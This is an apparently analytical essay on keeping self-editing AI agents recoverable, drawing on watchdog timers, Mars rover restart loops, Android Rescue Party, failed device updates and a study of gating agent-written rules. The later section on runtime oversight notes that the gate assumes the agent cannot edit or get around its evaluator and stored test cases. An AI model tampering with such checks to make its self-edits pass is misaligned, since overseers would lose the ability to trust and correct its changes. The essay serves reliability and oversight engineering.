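The tasks in a car's brake controller repeat every few milliseconds, so a watchdog can have a tight time limit. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* recommends a limit slightly longer than the period of the slowest task. An agent has no such period, because it may edit a file in a fraction of a second, wait several minutes for the model to answer, and then run a test suite for half an hour.

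If the agent's main loop sends the heartbeat, none goes out during those waits, and the 90-second alarm will kill a healthy agent mid-task. Raising the limit to 40 minutes stops the false alarms, but a dead agent can then go unnoticed for that long. Programmers therefore tend to put the heartbeat in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main loop. This repeats the timer-interrupt mistake, because a regular heartbeat then shows only that its own thread is alive. The main loop may have been waiting since yesterday for a reply that will never come.

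*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name, in which a language model writes small agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. Each agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the system also limits how long each call to the agent's main function may take.

A single limit suits these agents because they do short, repetitive jobs such as counting the people in a camera image. A general-purpose agent needs different limits for different steps. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* recommends that the monitored program report only that it has made progress, and that the watchdog decide whether the progress is fast enough. An agent could report the number and type of each step as it begins. The supervisor would then allow, say, 10 seconds for a file edit, 10 minutes for a model call and 40 minutes for a test suite. It would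 detect a hang during a file edit after 10 seconds, whereas a single limit long enough for the test suite would delay detection for up to 40 minutes.

Step reports still don't reveal when an agent is running the same failing command all night, because its step number keeps going up. Only a limit on total time or steps helps in that case, much like the limit Curiosity's engineers added. OpenClaw limits its built-in repair agent to at most ten minutes and 40 tool calls.

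False alarms also do more harm with agents than with most devices. A brake controller resumes its work after a reset, but an agent may lose half an hour of work or repeat an action it finished but had not yet recorded. OpenClaw's safe restart command therefore waits for current work to finish, but restarts anyway after five minutes because a hung task would otherwise block the restart forever.

### Spirit's restart loop

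The Mars rover Spirit kept restarting because each restart loaded the fault again from storage. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, gives the engineers' account of how they dealt with it.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. At every start, the software built an index of those files in working memory. A design error left deleted files in the index, so the index grew with every new file. On January 21, 2004, less than three weeks after landing, the index used up all the free memory. The task that had requested more memory stopped, a health check detected this, and the software forced a reset. The restarted software built the same index from the same files, ran out of memory again and forced another reset.

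The health check worked as designed, and so did the routine that switched between two copies of the software at successive restarts. But both copies read the same files, so switching between them changed nothing. An agent with two good code slots and one overgrown memory file could fail in the same way.

The loop also kept Spirit on overnight, draining its batteries, because the stopped task held a lock on the file system, which the shutdown procedure needed. The rover couldn't send any of its recorded data either, so the engineers had to infer much of the problem from when it transmitted and at what data rate.

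Two features saved the Spirit rover's mission. Its software waited before each forced reset, in a repeating pattern of 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, which gave people on Earth time to intervene. One transmission ran to its full length only because it fell within an hour-long wait. The rover also had a "crippled mode", which controllers could request through a command that the hardware handled by itself. In this mode, the software ignored the flash memory and created a small, empty file system in working memory under the same name as the one in flash. The rest of the software ran as usual, but it had a tenth of the storage and lost its files when the power went off.

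The engineers used crippled mode on the third day after the failure and regained control. They had to request it again each morning because losing power cleared the setting. Over the next 11 Martian days, they deleted old files, then erased and rebuilt the file system. That April, they installed software that enters crippled mode automatically after several resets, with an option to make the mode permanent. They also added a time limit and a backup timer to the shutdown procedure. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode. The project took the idea for the mode from the earlier Mars Pathfinder.

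### Escalating from a restart to a factory reset

Android 8 added Rescue Party, which automatically applies stronger remedies when a confirmed version later starts crashing, a case that boot retry counts don't cover. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Rescue Party*, the feature activates when `system_server`, the process that runs Android's core services, restarts more than five times in five minutes, or when a system app that is supposed to run all the time crashes more than five times in 30 seconds.

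Rescue Party then clears or resets more at each successive level, letting the phone run after each one to see whether it recovers. In Sharkey's original version, described in *Introduce RescueParty*, the early levels clear experimental settings, and the last restarts the phone in recovery mode and offers to wipe it. Sharkey had to store the restart count outside the memory of the program being restarted, as an agent's supervisor must also do, because each restart would otherwise reset the count to zero.

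The order makes sense because clearing an experimental setting does the owner almost no harm, while a wipe deletes everything stored only on the phone. The owner has to confirm the wipe. A code change, *Restrict Rescue Party factory reset packages* (Corkery, 2021), also limited the faults that can lead to a wipe to restart loops and repeated crashes of those always-running system apps. Each level can take up to five minutes, and the Android Open Source Project tells manufacturers not to add more levels, since an owner whose phone stays unusable for longer is likely to call support.

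Since Android 16, Rescue Party has been part of a module that can be updated separately, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Crash Recovery*. Faults in the recovery code are therefore quicker to fix, but an update can now also break that code.

Rescue Party leaves the last decision to the person holding the phone. An agent on a server may have nobody nearby for hours, so what it does between restarts matters more.

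### Growing delays, and faults that no restart can fix

An agent that restarted as often as Moto's gateway would do so nearly 2,800 times a day. If each start calls the model, the restarts are also expensive. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure. If the delay starts at one minute and doubles up to a limit of one hour, an agent that crashes as soon as it starts will restart 28 times in the first day.

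Similarly, after a run of crashes, Wactorz lengthens the delay between restarts to minutes and then to as much as an hour, but it never stops trying. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that an outage of something the agent depends on usually ends, whereas an agent the system had given up on would stay down until someone noticed. The agent may still stay down for up to an hour after the outage ends, so the owner should be able to trigger an immediate retry.

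The supervisor restarts the crashed agent and leaves the others running. QNX's *Software watchdog* recommends such partial restarts for embedded systems because users may not notice them. It also suggests saving a dump of the failed program first, so that developers can still find the fault.

Wactorz makes an exception for agents whose code does not compile, reporting them to the user instead of restarting them. This is sensible, since the same broken code will fail the same way every time. The same applies to a missing settings key or an unsupported model name. A supervisor could recognize many such cases without understanding the error, by checking whether the agent fails at the same point with the same message at every start.

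When code compiles but keeps failing, Wactorz sends the code and the error message back to a language model for repair. Kasnesis and colleagues demonstrated this with a people-counting agent that the user had asked to divide by zero once the count reached ten. The agent failed three times in four seconds. The model then rewrote the code, and the agent continued counting from ten but no longer did the division. Kasnesis and colleagues note that a repair gets an agent running again but does not restore what the user intended. They report one run of one scenario and give no success rate for repairs.

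Compared with Curiosity and Spirit, Wactorz has two weaknesses. First, the supervisor and the agents on the main machine run in one process, so agent code that never gives up control of their shared loop could freeze the supervisor too. On remote machines, an outside watchdog monitors the whole process. Second, a restarted agent always reloads its saved state. That kept the count intact in the demonstration, but if the state causes the crash, the agent will keep crashing, now once an hour. Crippled mode let Spirit start without its saved state, but the Wactorz supervisor has no equivalent step for its agents.

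### What a reduced mode for an agent leaves out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a reduced mode for troubleshooting. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the `--safe-mode` option disables plugins, skills, custom instructions, connections to outside tool servers, automatically saved memory, and hooks (commands that run at set points in a session). Login, model choice, built-in tools and permissions work as usual.

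This is close to what a self-editing agent needs. Everything on the first list can change from day to day, often through the agent's own edits, while the rest comes mostly from the maker. The agent can still read files, edit them and talk to its owner, so it may be able to repair itself. It should leave its memory on disk without loading it. It can then open the memory files one by one as ordinary text to look for the damage. Spirit's trick of using an empty file system with the same name would also work. If the supervisor puts an empty folder where the agent expects its memory, the rest of the harness can run unchanged.

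A reduced mode also helps to locate a fault. If the agent works in safe mode, one of the disabled parts probably caused the failure. If exactly one of 16 plugins is faulty, an operator can find it in four more starts by enabling half of the remaining candidates each time.

Claude Code's safe mode keeps the user's choice of model, so an agent with feralghost's mistake would fail in safe mode too. A recovery mode should use a model that the supervisor has recorded as working recently. Claude Code has a separate option for naming fallback models in case the first is unavailable, for example because the provider has retired it.

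Leaving out learned rules can also make an agent less careful while its access stays the same. For example, it may lose a note in its memory that it must never touch the customer database. Claude Code partly avoids this by keeping permissions and an organization's central policy in force during safe mode, but rules that exist only as text in the agent's instructions no longer apply. An agent in reduced mode should therefore have narrower permissions than usual, perhaps limited to its own folders and a single channel to its owner.

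### Handing the repair to another agent

If the agent cannot repair itself even in a reduced mode, another agent may be able to. Trilogy AI's *[Postmortem] When Your AI Tools (OpenClaw) Keep Crashing* (2026) describes a day when OpenClaw crashed more than 15 times between morning and late evening. Each time, the operator, who was away from the development machine, used Claude to diagnose OpenClaw and get it running again. For most of the day, these repairs did not fix the underlying cause.

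OpenClaw now has a command for such repairs. According to OpenClaw's *Triage*, the command collects diagnostics, removes secrets and private messages, and starts a coding agent it finds on the same machine, with instructions to repair the installation and verify the result. It looks for OpenAI's Codex first, then Claude Code and eight others. It starts Claude Code in safe mode where possible, so that the project's start-up hooks can't delay the repair.

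After the built-in agent attempts a repair, OpenClaw reruns its own checks rather than relying on the agent's report that the fault is gone. After a failed update, it also verifies the installed version and the gateway. This solves part of the Wactorz problem, but checking the installation doesn't show whether the agent still does what its owner wants.

OpenClaw has also restricted automatic repairs. In an earlier version, a gateway in a crash loop could start a repair agent automatically, and after an update failed in a terminal, 30 seconds without a reply counted as consent to a repair. A missing reply now counts as a refusal, and after an unattended failure OpenClaw only saves diagnostics and a command for the owner to run. This prevents a repair agent from changing a broken system unsupervised at the owner's expense, but an agent that fails at midnight may stay down until morning.

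How much a repair agent can help depends on what it shares with the broken one:

| What has failed | Same model, separate harness | Different provider, same machine |
|---|---|---|
| A setting or code edit in the broken agent's harness | can repair it | can repair it |
| The provider's service, or the owner's account there | fails too | can repair it or switch providers |
| The model's judgment in making the edit | may repeat the mistake | somewhat more likely to notice |
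| The machine's disk or network | fails too | fails too |

Curiosity's backup computer had the same software and the same type of flash memory as the main one, so the rover's engineers had reason to doubt it too. It worked, probably because the fault was in a single memory chip. Similarly, a second copy of an agent's model works well for repairing a misplaced setting, but it is a poor choice for reviewing a misguided edit made by that model, and it is useless when the model's provider is down.

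OpenClaw's repair command doesn't guarantee a repair agent from a different provider. If the broken agent runs on an OpenAI model and OpenAI's Codex is installed, the command uses Codex by default. If Codex cannot start, the command prints instructions and stops without trying the next agent, though the owner can choose another by name. Because the command is part of OpenClaw, it may not start if the installation is badly damaged. An operator who relies on a repair agent should install one from a different provider and check regularly that it can still log in, since the program can be installed without a working account.

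Restoring a saved version avoids most of these dependencies. According to *Rollback and recovery*, OpenClaw's updates, checks and rollbacks need no language model, so they still work when every provider is down. A supervisor should try a rollback first and call a repair agent only when no saved version works.

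## What failed device updates show

Two slots keep a saved version ready, but device makers rarely publish failure rates for their updates, so it is hard to tell how much the second slot helps in practice. The Android Open Source Project's *Frequently asked questions* reports that in May 2017, 95% of owners of Pixel phones, which have two slots, were running the latest security update after a month, compared with 87% of owners of Nexus phones, which have one.

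Those percentages measure how many owners had installed the update, not how many phones an update disabled. A phone with two slots installs an update in the background, so its owner has less reason to postpone it. The remaining 5% of Pixel owners and 13% of Nexus owners include everyone who had put off updating.

Accounts of individual failures are more useful. They don't give a rate either, but they show where each recovery path broke.

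### A corrupted image and the wrong firmware

Two slots, each holding a copy of the system, work best against an update that stops halfway. According to the Android Open Source Project, a failed installation on a phone with only one copy usually left the phone unusable, unless it had rejected the package before writing anything. A phone with two slots keeps running the old version and can try the update again later.

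The electric-car maker Rivian had a failure of this kind on November 13, 2023, when it released software update 2023.42. It cancelled the update within two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). The update disabled most of the infotainment system. Drivers could also lose the controls for defrosting the windshield, which led to a safety recall. Rivian's software head, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that the update had affected around 3% of customers' vehicles.

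Rivian had tested the intended version for over a month on at least 1,000 vehicles, but in the final step somebody selected the wrong link and sent out a different build with the wrong security certificate. That build had run on at least two developers' vehicles without trouble from the certificate, but on customers' vehicles the update hung and left a corrupted image.

Neither Bensaid nor the recall report mentions a spare copy of the infotainment software. The phone app and the vehicles' critical systems still worked, and engineers used them to deliver a repair remotely. Rivian released the repair two days after the faulty update, and all 1,463 vehicles had it by November 19. If the vehicles had had two software slots and started the new version on trial, they could probably have returned to the old version by themselves on the first evening.

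MOSS avoids Rivian's mix-up by testing the same image that it later installs. But an agent could still have a problem like the one with the two developers' vehicles, because a new version can pass its trial with a developer's login and broad permissions, then fail with the owner's.

On August 7, 2017, the smart-lock company LockState sent its 6000i locks firmware meant for its 7000i locks (Threatpost, 2017). First-generation 6000i locks malfunctioned and lost their connection to the company's servers, so LockState couldn't repair them remotely. The fault affected more than 500 customers, many of whom could still use a physical key. Customers could either mail in part of the lock for a repair that took 5 to 7 days or wait 14 to 18 days for a replacement.

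Gizmodo's *Smart Locks Used by Airbnb Get Bricked by Software Update* reports that, according to LockState's chief executive, the update disabled about 8% of the locks that received it. Companies seldom publish this figure. If each customer had one lock, the wrong firmware went to about 6,000 locks. A trial on two of those locks, chosen at random, would have missed the fault 85% of the time (0.92²), and a trial on 50 would have missed it 1.5% of the time. An agent with one owner has no group of 50 to try an edit on, so its single trial has to be more thorough.

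Neither news report mentions a second copy of the firmware in the locks. A second copy would have saved them only if each lock had to reach LockState's server before confirming the new version. A lock that confirmed any firmware able to start might have kept the faulty version. Android's stricter standard for marking a slot successful guards against this.

### Changes outside the slots

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of detection rules to its sensor, a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. The file put about 8.5 million Windows computers into restart loops, by Microsoft's estimate. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

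CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in the number of input values for one type of rule. A definitions file specified 21, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for about five months, because every rule of that type accepted any value in the 21st position and the sensor never read that value. On July 19, a new rule required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry that didn't exist, and because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

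CrowdStrike used a program to check new rules before release, but that program also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. feralghost's unsupported model name passed OpenClaw's checks for a similar reason. A setting can have the right form even when the running software can't use it. A supervisor should therefore load new settings into the actual program before relying on them.

CrowdStrike tested new sensor code at length, but it classed the rules as configuration data and released them without a staged rollout. It reverted the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. During that time, the file reached more than 100,000 of the affected computers a minute on average. A computer caught in the loop could not download the correction, because the sensor loads early in every start. Technicians had to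 start these computers in safe mode and delete the file by hand, and many computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

The old rules had worked, but nothing on the stranded computers was set up to count failed starts and restore those rules. A second copy of Windows would have helped only if it had its own older set of rules. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, more tests of each new rule and a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

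In October 2024, Samsung released an update to its SmartThings Framework app through its own app store, and Galaxy S10 and Note 10 phones then restarted endlessly (CyberInsider, 2024). Samsung suspended the update and acknowledged a "limited number" of cases in a statement, without giving a count (Android Authority's *Warning*, 2024). Users in Korea reported that service centers could repair the phones without erasing them. Owners who couldn't get such help had to wipe their phones. Android stores app updates with the owner's data, outside the system slots, so a phone that switched slots would have started the same faulty app again.

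In March 2025, Claude Code's updater damaged some of the computers it ran on. Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware* reports that when users had installed the program with administrator rights, faulty update commands changed system folders that are normally restricted. In the worst cases, the computer crashed, and users had to create a rescue instance, a separate working system from which to repair the files. The article doesn't report how many computers were affected.

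Anthropic's *Common installation issues* explains how to repair a Linux system after a command has changed the ownership of its system folders. The repair requires administrator rights, which users normally get through the `sudo` command. But `sudo` runs only if the administrator account owns its file, so it stops working once that ownership changes. The user therefore can't repair the system while it is running normally, and has to restart it in recovery mode or from a USB stick.

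Restoring an older copy of Claude Code would not have repaired the damage, because the update had changed folders that belong to the operating system. An updater without administrator rights couldn't have made those changes. Anthropic removed the faulty commands.

### Damaged data

In October 2023, some Pixel owners lost access to their files after updating to Android 14. The fault affected the Pixel 6 and later models with more than one user profile, including guest and child profiles, according to Google's explanation in HotHardware's *Google Confirms An Android 14 Bug Is Wreaking Havoc On Pixel Devices*. Some phones only showed errors saying that their storage was full or inaccessible, while others restarted endlessly. Google published no count of those affected, but Pixel Envy's *Fixing Google’s Most Recent Pixel Storage Issue Requires Developer Tools* quotes a press report of more than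 500 comments on one support thread.

These phones had Android's protection against bad system updates, but it didn't save them. The new version could start, so the phones presumably marked it as working before the fault appeared. The fault involved the owner's data, which the old and new versions share.

Google first released a smaller update to keep the fault from reaching more phones. It then promised a repair that would restore access to files without a factory reset, as 9to5Google (2023) reported. That repair arrived in November, but owners whose phones were stuck in a restart loop had to wipe them before they could install it, according to Android Authority (2023).

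Server software has the same weakness, and researchers have studied it far more systematically. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 123 failures that users and developers had reported in eight open-source systems for storing and processing data on many machines. Cassandra, a database, accounted for 44, and HDFS, a file system, for 38. The study counted only failures that require an upgrade to occur, excluding bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version and harmful changes to settings.

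About 63% of the failures came from a mismatch between the old and new versions. Of those, 60% involved stored data and the rest involved messages between machines. In Mesos, which manages the machines in a cluster, the new version required every saved checkpoint to contain an ID that the old version had never written, so the upgrade brought down every worker machine.

A failure in HDFS did more lasting damage. The new version could load a file list in an old format, but it left one internal table empty. It later saved the list in the new format without that table, and when it tried to load the result, every file was lost. A trial start that ended after the first load would have passed this version. A supervisor could catch such faults by letting a new agent save its state and then restarting it before confirming the update.

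Upgrade failures were also more serious than ordinary ones. In the systems that use a "Blocker" label for the most urgent problems, developers gave it to 38% of upgrade failures and 10% of other bugs. About two-thirds of the upgrade failures affected all or most users, and 28% brought down the whole cluster. Some systems had a standby machine, but it ran the same software as the main one and crashed on the same data. Both copies of Spirit's software failed together for much the same reason.

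Of the 112 failures with usable version information, 70 were found only after release. Most would have been easy to reproduce. Close to 90% didn't depend on timing, over 80% appeared between consecutive versions, and 57% needed only one worker machine. The corresponding test for an agent takes little effort. The supervisor lets the old version create some memory and sessions, then starts the new version on a copy of them.

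Two other HDFS failures are relevant to setting a watchdog's timeout. In one, a program writing data waited 30 seconds for a storage machine to return, then marked it as bad. That was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. In the other, machines spent so long deleting old files after the upgrade was finalized that their heartbeats arrived late, and the operator who reported the fault saw the system lose hundreds of working machines. An agent's supervisor should allow extra time during the first start after an update and during the cleanup after the update is confirmed.

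Such mismatches remain common. Chameleon's *UpFuzz* reports that the Purdue University tool of that name, which won an award at a 2026 conference on networked systems, found 15 previously unknown upgrade failures in the latest stable releases of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, another database.

### Two Mars spacecraft

Viking Lander 1 had worked on Mars for more than six years when a software change apparently cut it off from Earth. Its batteries were wearing out, so on November 19, 1982, controllers sent commands for a new charging routine. They never received a reply. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that engineers soon realized they had written the routine into memory that held the main antenna's pointing directions, so the antenna no longer pointed at Earth.

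One of the lander's two receivers had failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna, so any correction to that antenna had to arrive through it.

In January 1982, controllers had installed a safeguard that would make the lander start transmitting by itself if it received no commands for about two months. They had designed it in case the last receiver failed, and it relied on the same antenna directions. The engineers still planned to listen for an automatic transmission on May 5, 1983, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), but they could receive one only if the antenna happened to point at Earth.

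For four months, engineers tried to reach the lander. They calculated where the misplaced data would make the antenna point and transmitted at high power, hoping the antenna would pick up commands from the side. They wrote software to send longer series of commands and tried to switch the lander to its spare transmitter circuit. In a last attempt, they sent commands to drive the antenna to its mechanical limits and then aim it at Earth again. The project gave up in March 1983 without regaining contact, so the explanation for the failure remains a well-supported inference.

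An agent that takes all its instructions through one chat app is in a similar position. If it edits the settings for that app incorrectly, the owner's order to undo the edit will not reach it. The supervisor needs its own channel to the owner, with its own login.

NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in 2006 after controllers tried to correct a mismatch between its two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), controllers updated an antenna angle in both systems in September 2005 but entered it with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but a later memory readout revealed it, and in June 2006 the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses.

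The misplaced data removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn. It also corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode, the state the spacecraft enters after a fault. Neither error had any visible effect for five months.

On November 2, a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The spacecraft's fault protection registered this as a stuck motor and switched to contingency mode, which turned one battery toward the Sun. When that battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery couldn't carry the full load, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. Controllers couldn't intervene because contingency mode used the corrupted direction and pointed the antenna away from Earth.

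The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were not adequate to catch the error. JPL reported that the board recommended, among other things, reviewing all non-routine changes to stored data more closely before upload. Agents would also benefit from regular tests of the fallback, because a fault in recovery settings otherwise stays hidden until someone needs them. The supervisor could start the fallback in isolation once a week and send it a test message. It could also check the recovery files against recorded hashes every day, so an unexpected change would raise an alarm within a day instead of after five months.

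*Why do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (Dumitraş, 2009) attributes most upgrade failures to procedural violations, such as missing or misordered steps. Delivery mistakes also played a large part in the device incidents. LockState sent good firmware to the wrong locks, Rivian released the wrong build, and both spacecraft teams wrote to the wrong part of memory. The OpenClaw agent made much the same mistake when it put a valid setting at the wrong nesting level.

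Testing the intended version of an update doesn't catch a mistake in delivering it, but checking the destination often can. An editing tool could require the agent to state what it expects to find where it wants to make a change, and refuse the edit if something else is there. Many coding agents already edit files this way, by replacing an exact piece of text. A supervisor could apply the same rule to settings and memory.

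### Returning 6,000 airliners to older software

Rollback can work quickly even on a very large scale. On October 30, 2025, corrupted flight-control data forced a JetBlue Airbus A320 to divert, and investigators suspected intense solar radiation as the cause. On November 28, Airbus told airlines to change the software on about 6,000 A320-family jets, over half the global fleet, according to ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*. Tom's Hardware's *Data corruption hobbles Airbus fleet, firm orders immediate software fix* reported that European regulators ordered operators to load an earlier version before the next flight.

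The rollback took around two hours per jet for about two-thirds of the recalled A320s (The Flying Engineer, 2025). By December 1, fewer than 100 jets still needed a fix (American Machinist, *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets*, 2025).

A trial start would almost certainly have missed this fault, because the aircraft flew normally until a rare event exposed it. Airlines could return to the older version because it was still available and engineers had reason to trust it. Fixing nearly the whole fleet took three days, but 29 days had passed between the incident and the order. When a fault doesn't stop the system, finding it and tracing it to a version can take much longer than rolling back.

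### Which failures two slots address

The table sorts these failures by their main cause.

| Cause | Cases | What two slots contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted or corrupted write | Older Android phones, Rivian | The old version stays intact and can take over |
| New version fails as soon as it is installed | LockState | The device goes back, provided that the test includes reaching the update server |
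| Damaged or unreadable data | Pixel phones, Mesos, HDFS | Little, because both versions use the same data |
| Change outside the slots | CrowdStrike, Samsung, Claude Code | Nothing, unless the changed files are moved into the slots |
| Broken recovery path | Viking Lander 1, Mars Global Surveyor | Nothing, if both copies depend on the same damaged part |
| Rare fault in a confirmed version | Airbus A320 | An older version to return to, once people have found the fault |

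Some cases fit more than one row. LockState's update also broke the recovery path, because the locks could receive repairs only through the connection the update disabled.

Phone makers put most of what they change into the slots. An agent's self-edits typically change a prompt, a setting, a skill or a memory, and a supervisor that saves only code leaves all of these outside the slots. The three rows where slots help little or not at all are therefore likely to matter more for agents than for phones. Besides code and settings, an agent's slot should contain its prompts, skills and exact library versions. If CrowdStrike's rules and Samsung's app had been kept in slots, changes to them would have counted as new versions, with a trial and a fallback. Memory can't simply move into the slot, because a rollback would then erase whatever the agent had learned since the update.

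### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many updates devices attempted, and almost no company publishes that number. LockState's 8% is the closest figure among these cases, though it describes one mistaken delivery. Rivian's 3% is a share of all customers' vehicles, including those that never installed the update. Microsoft put the CrowdStrike failures at under 1% of all Windows devices, many of which didn't have CrowdStrike's software.

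Research samples have a similar gap. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 7 of 198 randomly chosen failures in distributed systems (about 4%) involved upgrades. In another study, 16% of 597 published reports on cloud outages involved them. Neither figure measures how many upgrades went well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also warn that some users may have solved a problem by returning to the old version and never reported it.

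Successful rollbacks attract little attention, so the public record makes slots look less effective than they are. Suppose that 1,000 updates fail, 900 because the new version doesn't start and 100 because it damages data. If slots allow recovery from 95% of the failed starts and none of the data damage, the public sees 45 failed starts and 100 cases of damaged data. Data damage then makes up 69% of the visible failures but only 10% of all failures. Android's quiet fallback skews the public record in the same way.

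The incidents therefore show how recovery can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. The data on self-editing agents are better in one respect, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs include the unsuccessful attempts that He needed to calculate success rates. An operator could collect similar data on recovery by having the supervisor record every attempted edit, the trial's outcome (confirmation or rollback), and any later human intervention.

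## Detecting an agent that runs but has got worse

A phone that starts, connects and can install another update is probably fine, because its manufacturer tested that version beforehand. An agent's behavior also depends on the text its model reads. A changed prompt or tool description can make the agent's work worse without causing a crash, a missed heartbeat or an error message, and all four of MOSS's probes would still pass.

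Even a company with a large testing operation can miss a decline in its agent's performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Users had been reporting worse answers since early March because of other problems. While investigating those reports, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the new line in place, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

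One of the earlier causes was a change on March 26 that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and staff use of the product, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. A third change had lowered the default amount of reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, and the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

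### Repairs that damage something else

Most self-edits start when the agent gets something wrong and writes a rule to prevent it. The obvious test is whether the rule fixes that failure. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rule passes this test but does damage elsewhere.

The study compared 16 matched pairs of runs. In each pair, the same agent did the same tasks in the same order, once unmodified and once with a harness that let it write lasting rules for itself. The pairs covered four models and four task sets from three benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The task sets were 168 tasks involving everyday apps from AppWorld, 10 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service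 tasks from τ²-bench. The agents attempted every task four times.

When the harness detects a failure, the agent writes a candidate rule, and a gate outside the agent decides whether to keep it. The gate replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure, with the new rule in force. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least some measures. An evaluator scores each replay from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. The gate keeps the rule only if:

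- the measure that the rule should improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed case, and
- no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

Suppose an agent has deleted the wrong file and writes a rule to check the path before deleting anything. If the relevant score rises by 0.30 and no other score falls, the gate keeps the rule. If the extra checking also makes a protected task run out of steps, the gate rejects the rule, even if it prevents every wrong deletion.

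After replay, the gate accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) fixed the fault that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked, and the other 172 didn't fix the fault. A test that checked only the original fault would therefore have accepted 631 rules, a third of which did detectable damage.

That third could be too low or too high. Two protected cases are a small sample of what an agent can do, and the gate doesn't select them for their relevance to the new rule, so it must miss some damage. But agents vary from run to run, and the gate counts any fall of 0.05 as damage. Five sessions scored on four measures give 20 comparisons. If each independently had a 3% chance of falling that far by luck, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules.

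Luck on this scale is plausible. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran unchanged coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Over five attempts, one of the best agents solved 76% of the tasks at least once but only 49% every time, so its result on 27% of the tasks varied between runs. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Their general finding still seems right, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's typical edit also broke nearly as many tasks as it fixed.

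The evaluator makes mistakes. During development, the language models that scored the sessions wrongly marked agents down for using the harness's own tools. This error appeared in 14% of a sample of their explanations, and new instructions reduced the rate to 0.17%. The design also assumes that the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored cases, and doesn't try to get around them.

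Without protected cases, the gate on Terminal-Bench accepted all 70 rules that the agents proposed. The harness couldn't replay sessions, so the gate checked whether the failure came back in the next three sessions.

Agents with the harness scored higher in all 16 pairs. Only two of the differences were statistically significant individually, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate, because the researchers did not run a version that accepted every rule without testing it. The harness raised total costs by 72%, and tasks took about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

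Rules that pass testing one at a time can also do harm together. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness at first scored 0.017 higher than an unmodified copy, but finished 0.016 lower as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or taken up too much of the model's input. The harness also retests its stored cases under the full set of rules, but it checks for a fall of 0.05 in a single case, and this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. To catch such a decline sooner, a supervisor should sometimes compare the agent with a version from dozens of edits ago.

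### How large a gain justifies the risk

The harness's 0.05 margins are a convention. Several of the researchers behind MOSS have worked out a more principled threshold, which Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, call the Two-Gate rule. It divides an owner's tasks into those the current agent fails and those it completes, and uses three quantities:

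- *Z* is the current failure rate;
- λ is what the failed tasks contribute to the overall gain, meaning the average gain on those tasks multiplied by *Z*;
- δ is the largest average change, up or down, that the owner will allow on tasks that worked.

In the worst case, the whole of δ is a loss, and it applies to the share 1 − *Z* of all tasks. The overall gain is then at least λ − (1 − *Z*)δ, so a change is safe to adopt if

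λ > (1 − *Z*)δ.

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and the allowed change is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Since λ already includes the factor *Z*, the average gain on failed tasks must exceed 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. In a set of 1,000 tasks, the change could break up to 40 of the 800 that worked, so it must fix more than 40 of the 200 that failed.

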